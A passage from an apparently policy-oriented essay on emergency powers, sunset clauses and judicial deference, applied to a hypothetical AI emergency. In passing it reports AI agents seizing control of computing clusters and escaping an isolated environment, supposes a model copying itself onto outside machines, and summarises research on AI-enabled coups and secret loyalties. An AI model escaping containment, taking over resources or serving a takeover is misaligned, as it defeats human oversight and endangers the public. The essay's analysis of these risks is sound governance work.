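- The event must be on a catastrophic scale. It is not enough that the police cannot cope.
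- It must already have begun, and catastrophic harm must be imminent, though the harm need not have happened yet.
- Military force must be the last resort.
- The whole federal cabinet must decide. It cannot delegate the decision to one minister, even when time is short.

The Court also confirmed that a deliberately caused event, such as an attack, can count as a "grave accident." Justice Reinhard Gaier dissented, arguing that the majority had in effect amended the constitution.

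Under the Court's reasoning, a severe enough AI incident could meet these conditions even though the drafters did not foresee one. The timing rule would be a bigger obstacle. If thieves had copied a dangerous model but not yet used it, catastrophic harm would probably not be imminent, and the army could not intervene in advance. If the model were already shutting down hospitals and about to disable the water supply, the government would not have to wait until the water stopped to act.

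The cabinet rule is less of an obstacle in an AI emergency than in a hijacking. A hijacked plane may leave ministers only minutes to decide, while the agents at Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to gain control of several clusters. Ministers could probably confer in that time if someone alerted them. Requiring a decision by the whole cabinet also prevents a single minister from both declaring the emergency and using the army, although all the ministers belong to the same government.

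The Court's distinction between help and force is more useful in practice. Soldiers who only give technical support do not count as deployed, so military computer specialists could help hospitals restore their systems at once. If the same specialists broke into a private data centre to switch off the AI, they would be using state power against its owner, and the strict limits on deployment would apply. They would probably also need a federal statute authorising the operation, because the Court required one for using force against aircraft.

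The 2006 ruling could limit the response in another way. If officials knew that cutting power to a region would kill patients on ventilators, they could not justify the cut just by counting the lives it would save elsewhere. The case is different from shooting down a plane, because the deaths would be a side effect and the state could try to evacuate the patients, which it would at least be required to do.

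In most cases, Germany would not need its emergency constitution to stop an AI system running in a German data centre. Ordinary police law lets officers order whoever is responsible for an immediate danger to end it. If nothing else will work, they can give orders to someone who did not cause the danger, such as the owner of the building, and the state then owes compensation. The people affected can challenge the order in court. These powers would not work if officials did not know where the system was running, or if it was running abroad.

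## Why temporary powers become permanent and what sunset clauses achieve

No German parliament has had to end a state of defence, but legislatures elsewhere have often left emergency powers in place after the danger passed. In November 2026 the US government extended for another year the national emergency that President Carter declared in 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), gives as reasons that relations "have not yet normalized" and that work on agreements from January 1981 continues.

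Entrenchment happens when emergency powers, or the position they gave their holder, outlast the emergency. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The US national emergency over Iran has a sunset clause that would end it each November, but a president renews it every year.

### How emergency powers outlast emergencies

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It let the police hold suspects for 48 hours, and for five more days if the Home Secretary agreed, and it let him bar people from Great Britain. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian, and Parliament limited them to six months. It then renewed or re-enacted them for a quarter of a century, until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them with permanent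 ones. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law in 1983, recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from its title because the words rang hollow.

Renewal was the safe vote, because few voters will notice if a member renews a power that nobody needs, but a member who ends it may be blamed for the next bombing. Labour, in opposition, voted against renewal for more than a decade after 1983, and Conservative ministers regularly accused it of being soft on terrorism. Labour abstained in 1996.

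France went through the same thing much faster. Its government declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, when attacks in Paris killed 130 people. A French government can impose an emergency for only 12 days unless parliament extends it by law. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

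After six extensions the emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a law signed two days earlier had copied its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still confine suspects to an area, search homes, close places of worship and set up security zones. The new versions were narrower, since a judge had to approve each search beforehand. They were due to expire on 31 December 2020, but Parliament postponed that date and in 2021 made the powers permanent. On Lazar's view a legislature is supposed to decide, once it has time, which powers the government should keep, so this need not count as a failure. But French legislators decided after officials had come to rely on the powers, which made them harder to give up than they would have been to refuse at the start.

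Whoever holds a power also controls much of the evidence about it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 of its surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent but gave a new end date to Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court's approval. Congress renewed Section 215 several times up to 2011. During those years the National Security Agency was using the section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Most of the public, and many of the members who had voted, learned this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. If a government took control of an AI model, the evidence about whether the model was still dangerous would probably be secret too.

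Agencies also build on a power until they cannot easily do without it. In September 2026 Trump renewed, for the 25th year, the emergency that President Bush had declared three days after the 2001 attacks. He also continued a companion order that lets officials label groups as terrorists and freeze their assets. According to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, the former Treasury official Julie Myers Wood wrote that nobody had decided to make this system permanent, and that it continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". She added that nobody wrote it with Venezuela or fentanyl in mind.

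Powers over AI have already grown in this way. Five orders have since amended the emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hackers. One was President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The National Emergencies Act

In many countries, the constitution lets a head of state suspend rights in an emergency. In the United States, however, the president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. According to ABC News' *The 911 presidency*, 150 legal powers become available only after an emergency declaration, including powers to take over the transport system and suspend environmental rules.

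In 1973, a Senate committee found that four old national emergencies were still in force, including Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. It requires presidents to announce each emergency publicly, and an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Both houses of Congress are also supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each one, but they have mostly ignored this duty.

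Under the original National Emergencies Act, the two houses of Congress could end an emergency by a joint vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision by its own vote alone, because any measure with legal force must go to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so it now needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency against a president's wishes. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's border wall emergency. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds.

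*Chadha* limits Congress and does not stop a state or a voter from suing over an emergency declaration. A declaration also gives the president only powers that are already in a statute. In August 2026 the broadcaster Wayne Allyn Root exaggerated the ruling when he told Trump that it let him declare an election emergency that nobody could challenge, and so impose voter identification without the Senate. Blaze Media's *Trump has media and left panicking over election national emergency threat* (2026) reports that Trump replied, "stranger things have happened".

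There were 38 emergencies in force in February 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Eye on Emergencies* (2021). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration since 1979. A count of its entries up to 24 June 2026 gives these totals:

| What became of the emergency | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 51 |
| A president ended it, sometimes by folding it into a new one | 32 |
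| It expired because nobody renewed it | 1 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Unclear, with neither a renewal nor a formal end on record | 6 |

Of the 51 national emergencies in force, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Biden signed, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. The one emergency that expired, in 2013, concerned Russian uranium, and President Obama had declared a new emergency protecting the same property a year earlier. The six emergencies whose status is unclear have probably lapsed in law, but a president can declare new ones. One of the six, from 2020, concerned the security of the electricity grid, and the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) declared a new emergency in August.

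These totals overstate the harm in one respect. Most of the old emergencies support financial sanctions on foreigners, and a sanctions list that lasts 30 years does less damage to democracy than a detention power that lasts one. The recent growth is harder to dismiss. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and 2025, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review, and Trump declared that many in the first month of his second term. A year later, one sentence in a White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026), renewed five orders.

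### What a sunset clause changes

Under a sunset clause, a power expires unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so its opponents no longer have to win a vote to end it. This matters because legislatures are slow, divided and busy, and they usually leave the default in place.

Emergencies under the US Act expire after a year unless they are renewed, but the president, who uses the powers, can renew them by signing a notice. Congress then has the difficult task of stopping him. A bipartisan bill in 2023 would have ended every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep it, but it failed. The law professor Ilya Somin has since renewed the call for limits in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). He and Joshua Braver want short expiry dates, congressional approval and closer review by judges, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits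 on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin is not neutral, since he represented businesses that sued over Trump's emergency tariffs.

Moving the vote to the legislature may still achieve little if members nearly always say yes. Suppose a power lasts one year, and legislators then vote each year on whether to renew it for another, with the same probability *p* of renewal. The power exists in its second year with probability *p*, in its third with probability *p*², and so on, so its expected life in years is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

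| Chance of renewal at each vote | Expected life | Chance of lasting beyond ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.1% |
| 80% | 5 years | 11% |
| 90% | 10 years | 35% |
| 95% | 20 years | 60% |
| 99% | 100 years | 90% |

The Brennan Center's list of emergencies allows a rough estimate of *p*, the yearly chance of renewal, for the United States. The emergencies on the list have been in force for a combined total of about 860 years, and 34 of them ended, or about one for every 25 years in force. That corresponds to a renewal chance of about 96% a year.

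Shortening the term of an emergency power helps less if more frequent renewal votes become a formality. If legislators vote every year and each vote is 90% likely to pass, the power's expected life is ten years. Voting every six months with the same chance of renewal cuts that to five years, but if the chance rises to 95%, the expected life is ten years again.

The chance of renewal is unlikely to stay constant. If it is 80% at the first vote, 90% at the second, 95% at the third and 99% from then on, because people get used to the power, the expected life is about 71 years, compared with five if the chance stayed at 80%. Ackerman's rising majorities would make renewal less likely over time. If they cut the chance from 90% to 70%, then 50%, then 30% at every later vote, the expected life is about three years. On these figures the early votes matter most, and they happen when fear is strongest.

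Sunset clauses have sometimes worked. After Snowden's leaks, section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress brought it back only with a ban on bulk collection of phone records. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses and the president could not agree on new terms. The end date let opponents of bulk collection refuse to vote for renewal until they got changes, instead of having to pass a repeal over the objections of the intelligence agencies. Their success also depended on Snowden's leaks, and legislators cannot count on similar leaks in other cases.

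Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and a Commons vote every six months. The first of those votes passed by 330 to 24. Most of the temporary powers nevertheless expired in March 2022, when the government no longer had much use for them. It had imposed its lockdowns under an older public health law with no time limit.

An end date also makes a harsh law easier to pass. A legislator who would never vote for a permanent power to detain people for a week may accept the same power for six months, as Parliament did in 1974. If renewal is likely, that legislator has voted for something close to a permanent law. The Cato Institute wants each renewal of an AI emergency to require new evidence as well as a new vote, which is sensible as long as the evidence comes from someone other than the holder of the powers.

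### State reforms after COVID-19

Michigan shows how a government can get round a time limit. A 1976 state law let the governor's emergency continue beyond 28 days only if the legislature agreed. At the end of April 2020 the legislature refused. Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended the emergency, declared it again the same day, and relied on a 1945 law with no time limit. On 2 October the state's supreme court ruled that she had been acting illegally without the legislature.

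Within days, the state health department issued new orders on masks and gatherings under a different statute, and a month later it closed high schools and colleges (Mackinac Center, 2026). The centre, a free-market institute whose lawyers helped bring the case, counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. It compares Whitmer with Trump, who turned to other trade laws after the Supreme Court rejected his emergency tariffs. Whitmer's defenders could answer that infections were rising steeply that autumn and that legislators had passed the health statute too. Either way, the limit in one law mattered little because officials could use others that had none. An AI statute with a strict 30-day limit would have the same weakness if a governor could fall back on a flood law that allows endless renewals.

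A governor's veto protects emergency powers much as a president's does. Michigan's legislature passed eight bills to narrow the emergency laws in 2022, and Whitmer vetoed them all. Pennsylvania's legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's emergency, but the state's supreme court, reasoning much as in *Chadha*, held that he could veto the resolution.

Pennsylvania's legislators therefore put the changes to the voters, which did not require the governor's signature. In May 2021 voters approved the 21-day limit and let the legislature end an emergency by a simple majority without the governor. Once an emergency expires, the governor cannot declare a new one on substantially the same facts unless the legislature agrees. That last rule prevents a governor from doing what Whitmer did in April 2020. Pennsylvania's legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency within weeks. In August it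 declined to extend the emergency over opioid deaths, which Wolf had been renewing every 90 days since 2018.

Pennsylvania's case suggests that changing who must act can matter more than the length of the term. The state's opioid emergency always had an end date, but it ended only when the decision moved from the governor to the legislature. It is unclear whether ending it was wise, since many people were still dying of overdoses. Kentucky and Ohio also set limits in 2021, both over their governors' vetoes. The Cato Institute regrets that all these reforms came after governors had used the powers, which made the reforms more partisan than necessary.

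### Whether emergencies weaken democracy

Entrenchment in a single country might be due to bad luck or bad leadership. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) looked for a general pattern in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 5 democracies in 100 would normally be in decline in a given year, about 8 in 100 would be in decline under an emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), by the same scholars, explains that a state of emergency appeals to leaders who want more power because it lets them weaken institutions while appearing to follow the constitution.

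Democratic decline may also lead to emergencies, because a leader who is already weakening democracy has more reason to declare one. Turkish democracy had been declining for years before a failed coup in July 2016. The government then declared an emergency, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and won a referendum on a much stronger presidency while the emergency was in force. When it ended in 2018, parliament put several of the powers into ordinary law. Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without an end date in March 2020, ten years after the country's democracy began to decline, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Lührmann and Rooney accept part of this, and compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and can also make the patient worse.

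A third factor may drive both. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers three ways terrorism could damage a democracy, and tentatively gives less weight to emergency powers than to the growth of the security state and the poisoning of politics. Either of these can happen without a declared emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's central government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A study that counts only declared emergencies would miss much of this.

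The pandemic allowed a partial test, because the virus reached nearly every country within months, whatever the state of its democracy. Researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy worldwide, scored how far the responses of 144 countries broke democratic standards. The worst violations were mostly in countries that were already undemocratic, which supports the view that emergencies reveal weakness as much as they cause it. The researchers also found no sign that breaking the standards saved lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt had similarly found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive larger emergency powers. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

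So the 59% probably overstates what emergencies cause. A better estimate would compare similar crises under different rules. Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) provides some data for this, coding the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. The direction of cause matters less for designing an AI law, because if would-be autocrats seek out emergencies, the law has to hold against the leaders who most want to abuse it.

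### AI and takeovers that nobody can reverse

An end date on emergency powers works only if people stop obeying orders given under those powers once the date passes. Britain's government left office in 1945 because soldiers, police and civil servants took it for granted that the vote would decide who gave them orders. In Germany, nobody was left to enforce the end date in the 1933 Enabling Act. Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse.

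*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a small group can hold power without persuading those people to help. The researchers worry about AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into a system during training, and a few people having sole access to the strongest capabilities. Davidson discussed the argument at length with podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The summary of another interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), distinguishes military coups, private groups that build their own armed force, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

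Emergency powers mostly concern elected leaders. Suppose a government takes over an AI company for 90 days to stop a dangerous model, and uses the company's other systems to monitor networks, draft orders and identify people who resist them. After 90 days, its legal authority expires. In the past, the government would have needed thousands of officials to keep using these powers illegally. With capable enough AI systems, it might need only a few dozen, and it could use the 90 days to identify officials willing to help.

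This argument concerns systems that do not yet exist, and no government has tested it. Critics also doubt parts of the reasoning. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that a person who seizes power this way must trust the AI completely because no humans are left to check it, which makes it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This makes a coup riskier for the plotters but hardly protects everyone else. Other governments, companies and opposition parties would also have AI, which could help them detect and resist a takeover. Plotters would also still need people to make arrests and guard buildings until machines can do that.

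However, the argument holds even if AI does not replace everyone. AI could still greatly reduce the number of people who must cooperate, and each reduction would make an illegal extension easier.

A sunset for AI powers would have to end the government's ability to use the AI as well as its authority to do so. The government could use a seized model only through servers that the company or a court controls, with credentials that stop working on the expiry date. Engineers who answer to the legislature could keep the logs. Officials should not receive a copy of the weights, because nobody could later prove that they had deleted every copy. These measures still depend on people being willing to let the credentials expire, and a government under pressure would look for a reason to extend them.

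## How courts treat governments that claim an emergency

Suppose a government orders an AI company to switch off its main model, claiming the model has copied itself to computers outside the company's control. The company denies this and sues. The judges may have to decide whether an emergency exists, whether the shutdown is necessary, and whether any law permits it. On each question they can examine the evidence themselves or accept the government's judgement without full review, which lawyers call judicial deference.

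British and American judges have nearly always deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. Their rulings on whether a measure is necessary have been mixed. They have been most willing to rule against governments on whether the law permits the measure.

### Whether an emergency exists

The US National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency". According to *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025), an early House draft included a definition, but a Senate committee removed it as too broad. When environmental groups and others sued over the border wall emergency, a federal judge in Washington ruled in 2020 that whether an emergency existed was a "political question", one for elected officials to answer. The judge found no standard for deciding how bad a crisis had to be to qualify. In 1987 an appeals court refused to treat an emergency as over merely because Congress had skipped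 the six-monthly meetings that the Act requires.

Glass thinks judges should interpret "national emergency" as they would any other phrase in a statute. He worries most about "partisan emergencies", in which the parties disagree about whether an emergency exists. The drafting history offers support both for and against judges interpreting the term. Congress considered defining it and chose not to, as the judge in Washington stressed. But the committee rejected the draft definition because it gave presidents too much room, so it is very unlikely to have wanted their discretion to be unlimited.

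A judge might find an AI case easier to decide than the border wall cases, because whether a model is running on outside computers is a question of fact, but whether illegal immigration amounts to a crisis depends largely on political values.

### Detention in the Second World War

Britain's Regulation 18B, as narrowed in 1939, let the Home Secretary detain people without trial only if he had "reasonable cause" to think them dangerous. Police detained Robert Liversidge in May 1940. He sued the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, for false imprisonment and asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by four to one that Anderson did not have to give any. The majority thought it was enough that he honestly believed he had reasonable cause.

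Lord Atkin dissented. He pointed out that "if a man has a broken ankle" cannot mean "if he thinks he has one", and accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive". British judges later came to agree with him, and in 1979 Lord Diplock said the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably so at the time. Members of Parliament had fought for a limit on the power, and the judges removed most of that limit's effect during the war.

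In 1942 the US Army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave much of the West Coast, and the government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed home, and a court convicted him of disobeying the order. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must be highly suspicious of any restriction on a single racial group, but he accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, warned that the ruling would remain available to any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need.

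In the early 1980s, researchers found that government lawyers in Korematsu v. United States had known of official reports contradicting the army's claims of disloyal activity by Japanese Americans, but had not properly told the Supreme Court. A federal judge then set aside Fred Korematsu's conviction, about four decades after it was imposed. In 2018 the Supreme Court's majority called the 1944 decision gravely wrong.

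### Derogation and the Belmarsh case

Human rights treaties require governments to justify both the emergency and the measure. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let a state suspend some rights temporarily, which lawyers call derogation, on these terms:

| | European Convention, Article 15 | International Covenant, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
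| Trigger | War or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation | A public emergency threatening the life of the nation, which the state has officially proclaimed |
| Limit | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same, and no discrimination solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion |
| Notification | The state tells the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it has done and why, and when the measures end | The state immediately tells the other parties the same things through the UN Secretary-General |
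| Rights that no state may suspend | Life (except deaths from lawful acts of war), and freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment | Life, freedom from torture, slavery, retroactive punishment and imprisonment for debt, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion |

The European Court of Human Rights usually accepts a government's claim that an emergency exists. In a rare exception in 1969, the commission that then examined complaints rejected a claim by Greece's military rulers that a Communist takeover threatened the country. The Court is stricter about whether the government's measures are necessary. In a 1996 case it accepted that Turkey faced an emergency in its conflict with Kurdish militants, but ruled that Turkey had gone too far by holding a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge.

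After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty. A new Act let the Home Secretary indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects whom he could not deport, often because they might face torture at home, and several were held at Belmarsh prison in London. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the government by eight to one. Only Lord Hoffmann found that there was no emergency threatening the life of the nation, saying the real threat came from "laws such as these". The other judges in the majority accepted or did not reject the government's claim of an emergency, but they ruled that the detentions were not strictly required, because some British citizens who posed a similar threat remained free and a foreign suspect could leave prison by going to any country that would take him.

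The judges could see this inconsistency without weighing secret intelligence. Similarly, if a government shut down one company's model as too dangerous but left an equally capable rival model running, a judge with no technical training could ask why.

The ruling did not free the detainees, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The government continued to hold them under the old powers until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with "control orders". These restricted suspects' movements and contacts, and could apply to British citizens.

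A government would probably not need to derogate from the European Convention to shut down a model, since the Convention already allows proportionate limits on property and expression in ordinary times. It might need to derogate to hold engineers without charge or search thousands of homes for stolen copies.

### Churches in the pandemic

In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (May 2020), the US Supreme Court voted five to four not to block a Californian rule limiting attendance at worship to a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials should have broad latitude when the science is uncertain, and that unelected judges lacked the expertise to second-guess them on public health.

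Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court voted five to four the other way. New York had limited worship services to 10 people in its worst-affected zones and 25 in the next most affected, while businesses it called essential had no such caps. The majority conceded that judges are not public health experts but said they must still protect constitutional rights. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that any reason for deference no longer applied as the pandemic approached a second calendar year. Roberts dissented, partly because the governor had already relaxed the rules for the churches and synagogues that sued.

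Glass sees a pattern in which courts defer up to a point and then review strictly. That seems right, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett had also replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and her vote decided the New York case. The New York limits were also tighter, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from the passage of time. A government that shut down an AI system could not know in advance how long judges would defer.

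### Whether the law permits the measure

In 1864, the US Army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court ordered his release because the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. Critics say the case is weak evidence of how judges act in wartime, because the Court decided it after the fighting had ended.

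The Court decided *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) while American troops were still fighting. The military had held Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, without charge since his capture in Afghanistan in 2001, and justified his detention with a short statement by a Defense Department official. Most justices accepted that Congress had authorised such detention, but most also thought Hamdi had a right to challenge it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the government must tell him the factual basis for holding him and let him answer it before a neutral decision-maker. Officials could still use hearsay, and the decision-maker could presume their evidence was accurate. The government released him to Saudi Arabia that October.

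In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court ruled five to four that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in federal court, and struck down a law that barred them from doing so. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian whom the United States had seized in Bosnia, had been held there for more than six years. That November, a judge examined the evidence, found that the allegation against Boumediene and four others rested on a single unnamed source, and ordered their release.

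### War and unrelated cases

Famous cases are a poor guide to how judges usually behave, so Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, studied six decades of the US Supreme Court's civil rights and liberties cases, starting in the 1940s. They matched cases from wars and other international crises with similar peacetime cases, so that differences in the justices' politics or the type of case would not distort the comparison.

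"The Supreme Court During Crisis" found that the justices were substantially more likely to restrict rights during a crisis in cases unrelated to it. For example, a person with an ordinary complaint about a police search had a worse chance of winning in wartime. The study found no evidence of an effect in the cases most directly related to the war, but these are much rarer, so an effect would be harder to detect.

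The researchers suggest that in war cases the justices stop balancing rights against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president followed the proper process. *Hamdi* fits this quite well, since O'Connor first asked whether Congress had authorised the detention. The researchers advise judges to give wartime rulings less weight in ordinary cases.

The wider effect of a crisis on courts may not last long. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the 2001 attacks, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. If judges reacted to a major AI attack in the same way, the shift might hurt people accused of ordinary computer crimes more than the AI company that challenged a shutdown.

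### The tariff ruling of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat take nine kinds of action, including blocking, regulating or prohibiting imports. Until 2025 no president had used it to impose tariffs. President Trump then declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and taxed imports from almost every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

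The Court ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, and that Congress always grants tariff powers explicitly. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear authority from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a tariff is a normal way to regulate imports.

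The Supreme Court decided the tariff case on the statute's wording, so it did not rule on whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were real emergencies or whether courts could review the declarations. *The Supreme Court Didn't Fully End the Trade War* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes Roberts on the government's position that no court could. The trade court that ruled first had also considered whether the tariffs suited their purpose, and it saw no clear link between taxing lawful imports and stopping drug smugglers, according to *US Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (Mondaq, 2026).

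On the evening of the ruling, Trump imposed a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to address balance-of-payments problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the government had earlier told an appeals court that this section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The 150 days were due to end on 24 July. The next day, Kurtzleben (2026) reported in *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat* that the administration had turned to several other legal routes.

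The ruling did limit Trump, even though he found other statutes. He had to replace a power that he claimed had no cap and no end date with one that had both. The other main tariff statutes require investigations first. *IEEPA not lone arrow in the quiver*, in The Indian Express, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling the trade court that one of them could take 270 days to investigate, 90 to decide and 15 to act, which he thought too slow for an emergency.

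### Chachko and Linos's test

A court that insists on clear authority will sometimes strike down a measure that nearly everyone supports. Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, propose a test that could save some of these measures. It applies to "transformative" measures, which take policy in a new direction instead of returning society to its state before the crisis. Courts usually require emergency measures to be necessary and proportionate. Chachko and Linos think transformative measures can never meet that standard, and would uphold one if it:

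- follows a severe crisis,
- is procedurally transparent and limited in time,
- has broad political consensus, and
- does not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups such as remote communities.

They reject Trump's border wall, which Congress had voted against, and Biden's cancellation of student debt, which no Republicans supported. They approve George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry, which the leading Democrats backed, and the European Union's pandemic recovery programme, which nearly doubled the EU's budget.

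Schmidt and Kimbrell, of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, object that a crisis can create a "mirage of consensus", because frightened people support measures they would normally resist and opponents keep quiet. They add that the Senate had voted down a rescue of the car industry and many Republicans opposed it, so the agreement was mostly among leaders. They think legislation is already the way to show consensus. They also find it odd to require a time limit for measures meant to change society permanently.

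Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that consensus is not enough, since a measure must also pass the stricter discrimination test and have a time limit. The internment of Japanese Americans supports this reply, because it was popular enough politically that a consensus test alone might have approved it, but it would plainly have failed the discrimination test. The objection about the car industry seems stronger, since it is hard to see how a court could find broad consensus for a measure that a chamber of the legislature has just rejected.

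Switching off one dangerous model would restore earlier conditions, so the usual test of necessity and proportionality would apply. Permanent government ownership of the leading AI companies would be transformative. Broad agreement on such ownership would be most likely just after an attack, when Schmidt and Kimbrell's warning about fear is most relevant.

### An AI shutdown in court

If the company denies that its model has escaped, the judge could settle the question of legal authority fastest, because it depends mainly on a public text. The judge in the border wall case found no standard in the word "emergency". A statute would supply one if it allowed a shutdown only when a system was running without permission on computers its operator did not control. A legislature should therefore write its most important limits into the definition of the power, because courts enforce such limits more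 reliably than they check a claim of necessity. The review clauses in AI bills also help little if the judge has no standard to apply.

Secret evidence makes necessity much harder to judge. Part of the government's case may come from intelligence, while the company holds the logs, so each side can withhold evidence. At a minimum, the approach in *Hamdi* would require officials to tell the company which machines they believe the model is using, which they could often do without revealing their sources. The judge could order the company to preserve its logs and give them to an independent examiner. *Korematsu* is a reason for judges to check what officials have left out as well as what they submit.

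Few people could examine those logs well, and many of them work for the company, its competitors or the government. American federal judges can appoint their own experts, but they would need to find them before a crisis and check their financial interests. An expert might want to test the government's claim by running the model in an isolated environment. OpenAI's agents broke out of such an environment in July, so the test could cause harm.

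The judge also has to consider which errors can be reversed. A company can restart a paused model but may never recover deleted weights, so the judge could allow a short pause on fairly weak evidence and forbid deletion until after a full hearing. If a hospital depended on the model, even a short pause could harm patients, and the judge might exempt that use. Officials should have to bring stronger evidence each time they ask to extend the pause, since a series of short pauses could destroy a company without any court deciding that the shutdown was justified.

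Most final rulings have come too late for a company in that position.

| Case | Measure | Approximate time until the highest court ruled | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roman Catholic Diocese* | Limits on worship | 7 weeks | Churches and synagogues |
| *Learning Resources* | Tariffs | 1 year | Importers |
| *Liversidge* | Detention | 17 months | Government |
| *Milligan* | Military trial | 18 months | Prisoner |
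| *Korematsu* | Exclusion from the West Coast | 2½ years | Government |
| *Hamdi* | Detention | 2½ years | Mostly the prisoner |
| Belmarsh | Detention | 3 years | Prisoners |
| *Boumediene* | Detention | 6½ years | Prisoners |

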